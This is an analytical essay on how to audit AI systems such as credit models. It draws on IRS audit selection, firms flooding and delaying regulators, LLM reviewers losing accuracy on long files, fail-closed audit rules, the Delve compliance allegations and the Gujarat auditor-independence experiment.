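Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency does not use race to select returns. It does not record race either, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They used about 148 million returns, mainly for 2014, and 780,000 audits.

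Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. The main reason was that the IRS chose to focus its principal programme for these claimants on people who claim too much credit, often by listing a child who does not qualify. The programme gives less priority to claimants who hide business income, although they underpay the most. Those claimants are disproportionately not Black.

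The researchers simulated a model that looked for the largest total underpayment instead. With the same number of audits, Black claimants would have faced fewer audits than others, and the IRS would have found more unpaid tax. Each audit would also have cost more, because business income is harder to check than a child's eligibility. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), examined how audits fall on different income groups, which depends partly on whether a model predicts that someone has underpaid or predicts how much.

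The IRS let some members of Elzayn's team see how it selects returns, on condition that they did not publish anything that would help taxpayers avoid an audit. They could publish the racial gap and trace much of it to the programme's aim, which the agency had already made public, but they could not discuss the details of the real model. An AI regulator could similarly keep its formula for choosing which lenders to inspect secret, while publishing what the formula is meant to find and letting independent researchers test whom it selects. Otherwise, a formula that favours cases that cost little to inspect could send most of the inspectors to small lenders with untidy paperwork, and nobody outside the regulator would know.

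### AI models that choose whom to audit

According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO (the US Congress's audit office), the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. Forty-three of the 126 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of them produce a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead.

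Oversight is limited. The agency can keep 65 of the 126 out of its public list because they are sensitive or are research projects, and GAO found that even the internal list omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported on five AI projects at the IRS, and only one had any documents on testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. These reports cover how the IRS manages its models and do not show whether the models find more evasion than the older scores did.

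The models also depend on human auditors. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Officials told GAO that fewer audits will leave them with less data for training models, and that they may not deploy one model for prioritising returns because there may be nobody left to do the audits. The inspector general, TIGTA, had already advised in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency could make more use of audit results in these models.

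If an authority audits only returns with high scores, it never learns about evaders who have learned to score low, and a model trained on those audits will keep missing them, however many audits there are. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of taxpayers, and Elzayn and colleagues relied on nearly 72,000 such audits to test other ways of selecting returns. An AI regulator should likewise inspect some lenders at random, including ones that look harmless.

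FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports that the IRS is piloting an AI agent for routine tasks after another system has flagged a possible fraud. Ecuador's tax authority had found the missing revenue but lacked the resources to pursue it, so help with follow-up may be more useful than a better score.

### Finding a third party for an AI audit

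A tax authority can compel employers, banks and customers to send it records every year, but an AI auditor usually has no such powers, and often nobody outside the firm has recorded what the system did. The lender is a fairly easy case because the credit bureau knows roughly how many people applied and each applicant knows the decision. But neither knows why the lender's model rejected someone, or which version made the decision.

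Lawmakers could create better records, as they did with electronic invoices, by requiring the lender to send every applicant a notice of the recorded outcome, with a copy to the regulator at the same time. If the lender then recorded 37 rejections as withdrawals, 37 people would receive a notice they knew was wrong and would have a reason to complain. However, the regulator would have to protect a large collection of sensitive data, and small lenders would need new software.

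The same approach would be much less effective for a chatbot. Users see their own conversations, but most can't tell whether an answer was wrong, and they don't know how the system treated anyone else. If the provider reports that 0.1% of its answers were harmful, there may be no outside total to compare that with. An auditor can verify the number of conversations from billing or network records. But as in Ecuador, a provider that has to report the right total can still put the damaging cases in a category that nobody else can check.

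## Overloading the tool, and what it should conclude when it cannot finish

Audit tools can run short of resources just as Ecuador's tax authority did, and a firm that knows a tool's limits can try to exhaust it through volume or delay. Whether this earns the firm a false pass depends on what the auditor concludes about the material the tool never examined. A fail-open rule counts an unfinished check as a pass, or at least lets the activity continue, while a fail-closed rule withholds the pass until the check is complete.

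### What an audit can run out of

Malware scanners have limits on time and computing power. ClamAV, a free scanner, stops working on a file after two minutes by default, and it also limits file size and how many layers of compressed files it will open. The manual on Arch Linux's website warns that without a time limit, certain files could lock up the scanner. By default, ClamAV raises no alert when a file exceeds the size limits. A note on Open Build Service, a platform for packaging software, explains that the scanner stops at the limit and marks the file as "OK", so the user sees the same result as for a file that the scanner has finished reading and cleared.

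A testing tool can run out of queries. If the lender allows 20 an hour, an audit of 400 queries takes 20 hours, but a margin of error of one percentage point requires 38,000 queries, which take 79 days. The lender can say the quota protects its servers, and this may be true.

Reviewing tools can read only a limited amount of text at once. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accept at most 1.05 million tokens (word fragments) per request and Anthropic's Claude models 1 million, which is roughly 750,000 English words. A tool can split a longer file into parts, but it may then miss contradictions between them.

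Staff are usually scarcer than computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so reading 100,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $5,000. If the tool flags 5% of them and a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the checks would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A firm that adds thousands of innocent documents that look suspicious therefore raises the auditor's salary costs far more than its computing costs.

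Security teams already have this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how analysts facing a constant stream of mostly worthless alerts start to suppress whole categories of them or look only at those the software rates as severe. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which analysts ignored 62% of alerts. Ignoring false alerts does no harm, but analysts can't know which alerts are false without opening them.

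### Flooding and delay

In June 2010 the commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis subpoenaed Goldman Sachs. The commission said the bank had begun sending it 5 terabytes of documents, the equivalent of 2.5 billion pages (Ellis 2010, *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel*). The commission's report was due by 15 December, and its chairman, Phil Angelides, accused Goldman of "a very deliberate effort over time to run out the clock". Goldman said it was committed to providing the information.

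The page count is probably too high, because it works out at 2 kilobytes per page. That is about right for plain text, but scans and spreadsheets take up far more space. Angelides had better evidence from other banks, at least half a dozen of which had answered the commission's questions in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). An auditor who sends the same questions to many lenders can make the same comparison, and a lender that sends a hundred times as much material as its competitors should have to explain why.

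A language model could now read the whole delivery, but 5 terabytes of plain text is about 1.25 trillion tokens, which would cost around $12.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price.

Delay can also exhaust an auditor's time. In August 2024 a US court ordered Apple to hand over documents about whether it had obeyed an injunction in its dispute with the games company Epic. Four days before the 30 September deadline, Apple disclosed that it had 1.3 million documents to review, not the 650,000 it had estimated, and asked for another fifteen days. Judge Thomas Hixson refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2024). Apple had filed a status report every two weeks without mentioning the larger number, which he thought it must have known for weeks. If it had spoken up earlier, the court could have discussed solutions, such as hiring more reviewers. Hixson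 called this a "classic moral hazard", because the documents could only hurt Apple and Apple controlled how fast it reviewed them.

The dispute continued after the deadline. By March 2025, Apple was fighting sanctions for withholding 55,000 documents, according to Daily Journal's *Apple fights sanctions over withheld App Store documents* (2025). A judge had found that Apple overused legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. Apple said it had acted in good faith. An auditor who enforces a deadline should therefore also check a sample of what the firm withholds.

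### Long files make AI reviewers less accurate

Even a tool that gets through all the material may review it poorly. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. Some errors were as simple as an impossible date, while finding others required comparing a claim with a table elsewhere in the document. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are old. The longest documents were also of different kinds, so length may not explain the whole drop.

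GPT-4o found more of the planted errors than the human experts did. For errors that required reasoning, it found 57% and they found 44%. But 72% of its flags in that category were wrong, compared with 15% of the experts' flags. A tool that raises so many false flags would quickly use up the time of the staff who check them.

Newer models also do worse with longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all were less accurate at the greater length. Many also more often answered questions about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air invented such answers 3% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000.

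Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant passage, which recent models do very well. On a test of retrieving passages from inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging the passage is a separate task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models that could find all the relevant text, and their performance still fell by 14% to 85% on longer inputs. It fell even when the researchers put the evidence directly before the question. They suggest that a model should first copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from the copy, which turns a long task into a short one. Retrieval scores don't measure this weakness, so it is unclear how much of it remains in the latest models.

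*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested somewhat newer tools, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), on known flaws in real C and C++ projects. The flaws they missed tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both missed a memory leak because they hadn't recognised the project's own function for reserving memory. When given a list of such functions, Codex found 90% of the leaks instead of 68%, and Claude Code found 96% instead of 80%.

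A lender's files are full of internal names and abbreviations. The auditor could require a glossary and check it against a few randomly chosen documents, in case the lender has left out an awkward entry. The auditor should also give the tool less to read at a time. *CTRAG* (2026), a test of automated compliance checking on 45 documents from one organisation, concluded that selecting the right passages matters more than giving the model more text.

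### Reading a random tenth

Suppose the lender submits 100,000 documents, 50 of which are incriminating, and the auditor can afford to review 10,000. If the tool starts at the beginning and the lender chose the order, it may find none of the 50, because the lender can put them all near the end. If the auditor instead picks 10,000 at random, each incriminating document has a 90% chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one is in the sample is

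1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

On average the sample will contain five incriminating documents. Even if the tool recognises only half of the incriminating documents it reads, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of finding at least one.

Random selection protects against a misleading document order but not against padding. If the lender adds 900,000 irrelevant documents, the same 10,000 reviews cover only 1% of the total.

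| Incriminating documents | Total submitted | Chance that a random 10,000 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 65% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% |

The last row matters because some breaches leave only one decisive document, such as a memo in which a manager orders staff to keep a model away from the auditor. The auditor would have to read 90% of the files to have a 90% chance of reading that memo.

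A mixture of targeted and random reading does better. Suppose 5,000 of the documents come from the team that runs the credit model, and the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the memo is among them. If the auditor reads all 5,000 and a random 5,000 of the other 95,000, the chance of reading the memo is 0.6 + 0.4 × 5,000/95,000, or about 62%. The random half is still necessary because if the auditor read only the credit team's files, the lender could learn to write its memos elsewhere.

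The lender must give the auditor a complete list of its documents before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the lender can remove a document after learning that the auditor has chosen it.

### Fail-closed defaults

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless a rule expressly permits it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to discover, because a user who is wrongly refused access complains and somebody fixes the problem, while wrongly granted access may go unnoticed in normal use.

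Audits have the same asymmetry, because a lender that wrongly fails will object at once and bring documents. One that wrongly passes will keep quiet, and the applicants it rejected won't know about the mistake. An auditor who treats unfinished checks as passes will therefore hear little about the resulting errors.

Legislators have written fail-closed rules for several kinds of inspection.

#### Refused drug inspections

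Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The agency doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the product.

FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of what may trigger the rule. A factory might refuse to let the inspector in, ignore attempts to contact it, or send its staff home and tell the inspector that it isn't producing anything. Other examples could also affect an AI auditor, such as handing over only some of the records, removing columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that inspectors can't search or sort it.

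The agency also says it may accept a delay if records are stored elsewhere, or if there are so many that the factory needs more time to compile them. The factory and the agency should then agree how long the delay will last.

Foreign factories that refuse inspection can lose access to the American market. Officials can detain their drugs without examining them, under an import alert that FDA republished in September 2026. FDA added a mention of remote assessments to the alert in December 2024 (FDA, 2026).

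A related set of bans shows how hard such rules are to maintain. ProPublica found that since 2013 the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on over 20 foreign factories, to prevent shortages. These factories were banned for failing quality standards, not for refusing inspection, but there would be the same pressure to exempt an essential drug from a factory that refused. The agency said it required extra quality checks before shipment and believed the drugs were safe. However, it did not routinely test them once they were on sale, and it did not inform the public. ProPublica's reporters later counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories. A complaint doesn't prove that a drug caused harm, but without tests the agency had little other evidence.

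#### Auditors that nobody can inspect

American stock exchanges list many foreign companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit them. For years it could not properly inspect those in China. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's securities if the board could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

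The trigger does not depend on who is at fault. When the PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, it cited the Chinese authorities' positions as the reason. The listed companies and their auditors had not necessarily refused anything. They faced the threat because they and the authorities behind them wanted access to American investors.

The act worked before the first ban was due. In December 2022 the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had secured complete access for the first time in history, and said that only the leverage from the act had made this possible. The countdown to delisting then started over, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023). The law gave the board access but could not make the audits good. Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, stressed that the decision concerned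 access, not quality, and said that inspectors had found numerous deficiencies, as they usually do in the first year in a new country.

#### Deductions without receipts

In American tax law, a taxpayer who claims a deduction generally bears the burden of proving it. In 1930 a federal appeals court softened this rule in the case of George M. Cohan, a Broadway entertainer who had spent heavily on travel and entertaining but kept no accounts. The court held that the tax tribunal should estimate his expenses instead of allowing nothing, and could make the estimate harsh because the missing records were his own fault. In 1962 Congress ended this leniency for travel and entertainment, where exaggeration was common.

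The default gives people a reason to reply, which most of the Ecuadorian firms lacked. But it also punishes honest people who miss a letter or can't find a document. In 2004 the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an ombudsman inside the IRS, studied low-paid workers who had asked the agency to reconsider after they lost a tax credit in an audit. About 43% recovered some of the credit, and those who did got back almost everything they had originally claimed, on average. People with a good case are more likely to ask, so the share of wrongful refusals among all audits was probably lower, though the credit was still a lot of money for people on low wages to lose over paperwork.

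### Unfinished audits that are not the firm's fault

The objection that fail-closed rules hurt honest firms also applies to AI tools. Voboril's *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that checks business loan applications at Austria's Erste Bank against the bank's own lending policies. The prototype applied 36 rules to each of 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks. It marked 290 as compliant, 41 as exceptions that staff must document, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as "missing information", and two as needing manual review.

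That is more than two unfinished checks per application, so a rule that refused every incomplete application would probably have refused most of them. The information was missing mainly because the policies or applications referred to other documents that the tool could not open, and an auditor shouldn't fail a firm for that.

A separate verdict of "not established" avoids both errors. Financial auditors have long had one, the disclaimer of opinion, for accounts they could not examine well enough to judge. With this verdict, the auditor neither gives the firm its pass nor accuses it of a breach, and everyone learns which documents to look for. But the tool has to use the category reliably. In one of Voboril's cases, the application listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the tool could not determine whether they also covered the new one. It should have reported missing information, but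 it raised no flag.

A firm that expects to fail would rather get "not established", so that verdict needs a time limit. When it expires, the lender should lose the right to use the model for new loans, just as it would after a fail. The penalty for obstruction should also be no lower than the penalty for a breach. If the maximum fine is €7.5 million for an incomplete file and €15 million for a proven breach, a guilty lender can save money by never completing its file. US drug law avoids this by treating a drug as defective if inspectors were not allowed to check it.

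Outages on the auditor's side should pause the deadline. It can be hard to tell which side caused a crash, since a huge or malformed file can crash a tool that was working well. The auditor can run a standard test file just before and just after the lender's file. If the tool processes the test file both times but fails on the lender's, the lender's file is the likely cause, and the lender should have to supply the material in another format.

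Small lenders have fewer people to compile records, and many already struggle to reach a minimum sample size. The auditor can help them, and protect itself from flooding, by limiting the length of the answers. It asks fixed questions, and the lender answers each in a page or two and names the supporting documents. The limit shouldn't apply to the archive behind the answers, because a lender that chose which documents to keep available could leave out the few that matter.

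A rival could also overload the lender's test account with traffic on the day of the audit, or an angry employee could delete a folder. The drug law counts only obstruction by the owner, operator or an agent, which should protect a factory from a competitor's sabotage, though perhaps not from its own staff. The act on foreign auditors gives no such protection. An AI regulator would do better to follow the drug law and let a lender repeat the check if it promptly reports sabotage.

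Appeals correct the remaining false fails, as they did for the workers who asked for their tax credit back. An appeal should go to a person who was not involved in the original decision and have a short deadline. If the lender automatically kept its pass while the appeal was pending, it could turn a fail-closed rule into a fail-open one by appealing every time.

### What each default costs

For a single unfinished audit, let π be the probability that the firm is breaking the rules, C_P the cost of a false pass and C_F the cost of a false fail. Failing open costs π × C_P on average, and failing closed costs (1 − π) × C_F. Failing closed is cheaper when

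π > C_F / (C_P + C_F).

If a false pass causes €4 million in harm to borrowers and a false fail costs an honest lender €1 million in lost business, an auditor that cannot finish should fail the lender whenever π, the probability that the lender is noncompliant, exceeds 20%.

However, π depends on the rule, because a fail-open rule gives guilty firms a reason to stop the audit from finishing. Suppose a regulator audits 100 lenders, 10 of which discriminate. Technical faults stop 5% of the audits at random, and audits that finish always reach the right verdict. The table compares the expected yearly cost of three rules. Under the third, a lender whose audit doesn't finish passes for one month and is then audited again under a fail-closed rule.

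| Rule | Only random faults | All 10 guilty lenders also block the first audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | €2.0 million | €40 million |
| Fail-closed | €4.5 million | €4.5 million |
| One-month pass, then fail-closed | €0.4 million | €3.6 million |

If honest faults are the only reason audits go unfinished, only one unfinished audit in ten belongs to a guilty lender, and failing open is cheaper than failing closed. But if even one of the ten guilty lenders learns to block its audit, the cost of failing open rises to €5.8 million and failing closed becomes cheaper.

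The temporary pass does best in both columns, but only because it is short. If all the guilty lenders exploit it, a pass longer than about 39 days costs more than failing closed. It would also lose its advantage if a lender could renew it by causing another fault. These figures leave out the cost of the second audit, and a real regulator would have to guess most of them.

Failing open is right when stopping the activity would do more harm than the breach. Suppose an audit can't finish checking a hospital's system for detecting blood poisoning. Switching the system off would cost €20 million in harm to patients, while a false pass would cost €4 million. The regulator should switch it off only if π is above 83%. If the system keeps running, the regulator can still withhold the certificate to give the hospital a reason to complete the audit. The exemptions for banned drugs would have been easier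 to defend if the FDA had published each one, tested the drugs and set an end date.

ClamAV similarly lets the user open a file by default if a real-time scan fails with an error, because blocking the file could disrupt the computer. This default suits a home user, who may lose an afternoon's work to a false block, more than a bank's mail server, where an attacker may be causing the error. It also suits an audit where the firm cannot cause the failure, such as a power cut at the auditor's office, as long as the auditor finishes the check once power returns.

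## Fabricated evidence and auditors who depend on the audited firm

A firm can pass an audit it should fail if someone fabricated the evidence and the auditor did not check it. The auditor may prefer not to check, because the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

### How compliance software collects evidence

The clearest recent example comes from data security, where companies that store other people's data often have to show their business customers a SOC 2 report. In the report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls, which are routine safeguards such as cutting off a former employee's access. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the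 standards. SOC 2 is voluntary, but many large customers will not buy without it.

Compliance-automation software gathers the evidence for these reports. It connects to the firm's cloud services, reads their settings and copies their logs. It also stores the firm's written policies, and staff upload screenshots of whatever it can't read directly. A setting read straight from the cloud provider is fairly hard to fake, though it may have been different the day before. A policy can describe things that nobody does, and a screenshot may show a laptop with the right settings when no other laptop in the office has them.

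The auditor is supposed to test all this independently. Suppose the lender in the earlier example says a manager approves every change to its credit model, and its software lists 300 changes with 300 approvals. The auditor should confirm from the model's version history that there were only 300 changes, then pick perhaps 25 and look up who approved each and when. If all 25 approvals date from the night before the audit, the control did not work, even though the software shows it as complete.

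Most vendors of this software are not accounting firms, so they can't issue the audit opinion themselves. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, some vendors have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to which they refer clients. Some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. The accountants quoted in the article, who compete with the high-volume firms they criticise, accept that the software saves work but worry that vendors push auditors to cut corners.

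Compliance vendors sell to the audited firms, which want clean reports quickly, so a vendor whose clients often failed would lose sales. Referrals pass this pressure on to auditors. An accounting firm that gets 200 clients from one vendor depends far more on keeping that vendor than on keeping any one client. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that business arrangements with these vendors can seriously threaten compliance with the profession's code of conduct.

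### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sold compliance software that it said used AI to do most of the work. It was worth about $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous author called DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of supplying fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using audit firms that signed without checking. Delve denies this.

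The main evidence is a Delve spreadsheet that was open to the public in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. All 259 Type II drafts allegedly had identical tests and results. Each reported that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff or their roles, and no departing customers, so the auditor could not test the related controls.

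These are facts about individual companies, so they should vary even though reports that follow one standard normally share wording. If each company had a 90% chance of going three months without a significant change in key staff or their roles, the chance that 259 unconnected companies all did so would be about one in 700 billion. If DeepDelver's count is right, the results almost certainly came from a template.

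A template does little harm if the auditor corrects it, so what happened between the draft and the final report matters more. DeepDelver wrote that some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in its own description. DeepDelver also compared drafts with published reports, naming two companies, and found that the only change to the text was an added signature. If that was typical, the auditors changed nothing else, though we can't tell from the text alone what they checked before signing.

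DeepDelver also described ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and employees whom Delve had marked as trained and checked although they had done nothing. More than half of the security measures listed on the public page of the author's own company allegedly did not exist. If so, an auditor who checked five of the listed measures at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing.

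#### Delve's answers

Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue audit reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that clients may choose their own auditor. It also said that the minutes and policies were templates for clients to edit. This is a reasonable defence of the templates, but it does not explain why a draft would contain test results when, by Delve's own account, the draft comes before the auditor's tests.

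About two weeks later, the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, gave a second answer in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Kaushik said the company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and stopping all automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign with fabricated claims and selected screenshots. If that is true, it is a good reason to distrust the author's selection of evidence. But Kaushik called the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so the company does not dispute that the file is its own.

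One of the audit firms that DeepDelver named, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business site Development Corporate.

#### What others have established

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust. This does not settle the allegations, because an investor can lose trust without proof of fraud.

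A class action in Texas names Delve as a defendant and alleges that the security certificates its client LiteLLM obtained through it rested on fabricated evidence. LiteLLM makes a widely used software library for connecting to AI models. In March 2026 hackers published two malicious versions of the library, and the recruiting company Mercor was among the victims. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reported in April that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. LiteLLM left Delve after the attack and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but a company might also switch just to reassure its users. The attack doesn't prove that the evidence was fabricated either, since a properly audited company can still be hacked.

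Delve's clients may have been deceived too. They paid for a product meant to make them compliant, and DeepDelver recalled a promise that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable. The Tech notes that some of these companies handle Americans' health records, which federal law protects with criminal penalties.

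But some clients knew more than others. DeepDelver admitted that the author's company had adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and had said nothing when Delve's software used them to give customers false answers. A manager who signs minutes of a meeting that never happened knows they are false, but one who reads "passed" next to an employee's name may honestly assume that somebody checked. An investigator would have to establish what each client knew before calling it a victim or an accomplice.

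### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price too low to cover proper measurements. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

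They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
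- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the engineers earned more.

Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. About 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report.

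The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between plants. The fall was largest among the worst polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish severely. Honest reports apparently reduced pollution because the regulator acted on the worst readings, which gave plants a reason to clean up.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

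Because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, it is strong evidence that the whole package made reports more honest and reduced pollution. It can't show how much each part contributed. The repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves, or auditors might have done better work just because they were paid properly. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, since by then the auditors had also learned that the checks were real.

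Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for those in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

A regulator of AI audits could measure the effect of each change separately by dividing lenders into four groups. The first would keep the old system, the second would get randomly assigned auditors paid from a pool, the third would get only repeat checks, and the fourth would get both changes. The results would help the regulator budget, because repeating one audit in twenty is much cheaper than selecting and paying every auditor.

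Pollution is also easier to check than many properties of an AI system. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, as should two auditors who send the same queries to the same version of a credit model with the same settings. But legal experts can disagree sharply about the same technical file, as they did in the benchmark by Marino and colleagues. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second reader of the file, they would learn to guess that reader's opinion.

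### Who controls an AI auditor

The lender has the same power over its auditor as the Gujarat plants had over theirs. It chooses and pays the audit company, supplies the test account and technical file, and can replace the auditor after a bad result. Employers in New York also hire their own auditors. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to examine general-purpose models, but when a company invites evaluators to place staff inside it, the company still chooses the evaluators.

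A regulator can require audited firms to fund their audits without letting them choose their auditors. Lenders, for example, could pay a levy into a common fund, so that taxpayers would not have to finance the audits, while the regulator drew each lender's auditor from a list of qualified companies. The auditor could serve a fixed three-year term, during which only the regulator could dismiss it.

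An auditor can also depend on the audited firm for equipment, and this dependence is easier to overlook. An auditor who works from a dashboard that the lender's software vendor runs sees only what the vendor and the lender have put there. The auditor should personally extract at least a sample of the evidence directly from the lender's systems.

A central fund does not help if the audited firm can reward the auditor another way, as Chinese cities apparently did by giving other contracts to the companies that ran their air quality monitors. An AI auditor should therefore be barred from selling anything else to the lender for some years before and after the audit, and from taking referral business from the lender's software vendor.

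#### Rewarding auditors without discouraging good ones

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game-theory model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail, even though it removes their reason to ignore violations. In the model, AI companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave. Some behave safely because their auditor is good. The auditor then finds no violations and earns no reward, so it can't recover the cost of the expensive tools that make it good. A flat subsidy for every auditor also fails, because a careless auditor can collect it without buying any tools.

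Bova recommends paying every auditor unless the government finds evidence that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Let g be the payment, c the extra cost of a good audit, and v the chance that the government discovers a violation the auditor missed. In a simple version, a good auditor whose client behaves safely earns g − c. A careless one whose client breaks the rules earns (1 − v) × g on average. Good work pays when

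v × g > c.

If a good audit costs an extra €10,000 and the government discovers one missed violation in five, the payment has to exceed €50,000. Without independent checks, the chance of discovery is zero and no payment is large enough. The model has not been tested on real AI auditors, and its assumption that careless auditors never find anything is too pessimistic. It still explains why paying auditors from a central pool may not work without repeat checks.

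### The case for letting firms pay

Firm-paid audits have advantages. A lender can choose an auditor that understands credit models, start the audit as soon as a new model is ready, and build on what the auditor learned the year before. A randomly assigned auditor may need weeks to learn the business, and a central office can become a bottleneck. Competition also keeps prices down, although in Gujarat it pushed them below the cost of doing the work.

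Reputation should give auditors some reason to be careful, but it matters little to customers who only need a document for their files. One accountant told Journal of Accountancy that a SOC 2 report is "not worth the paper it's on" if a business partner rejects it. But DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at the report at all.

Safeguards can preserve some of these advantages. The lender could pay the full fee before the audit begins, so that it can't withhold money if it fails. The regulator could also draw three auditors at random and let the lender reject one, so that the lender could avoid an auditor who lacks the right expertise without having a free choice.

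#### Spot re-audits

The most useful safeguard is probably unannounced repeat audits by the regulator. Suppose an audit company has 50 lenders as clients, each worth €100,000 in future profit, and a lender that fails its audit takes its business elsewhere. The regulator repeats 5% of audits, detects 80% of the false passes among them, and withdraws the company's licence if it finds one. The company therefore has a 4% chance of losing its licence for each false pass it gives.

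If five of the 50 lenders discriminate, passing all five protects €500,000 of business but creates a 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, chance of losing all €5 million. The expected loss is about €920,000, so the company does better by failing them.

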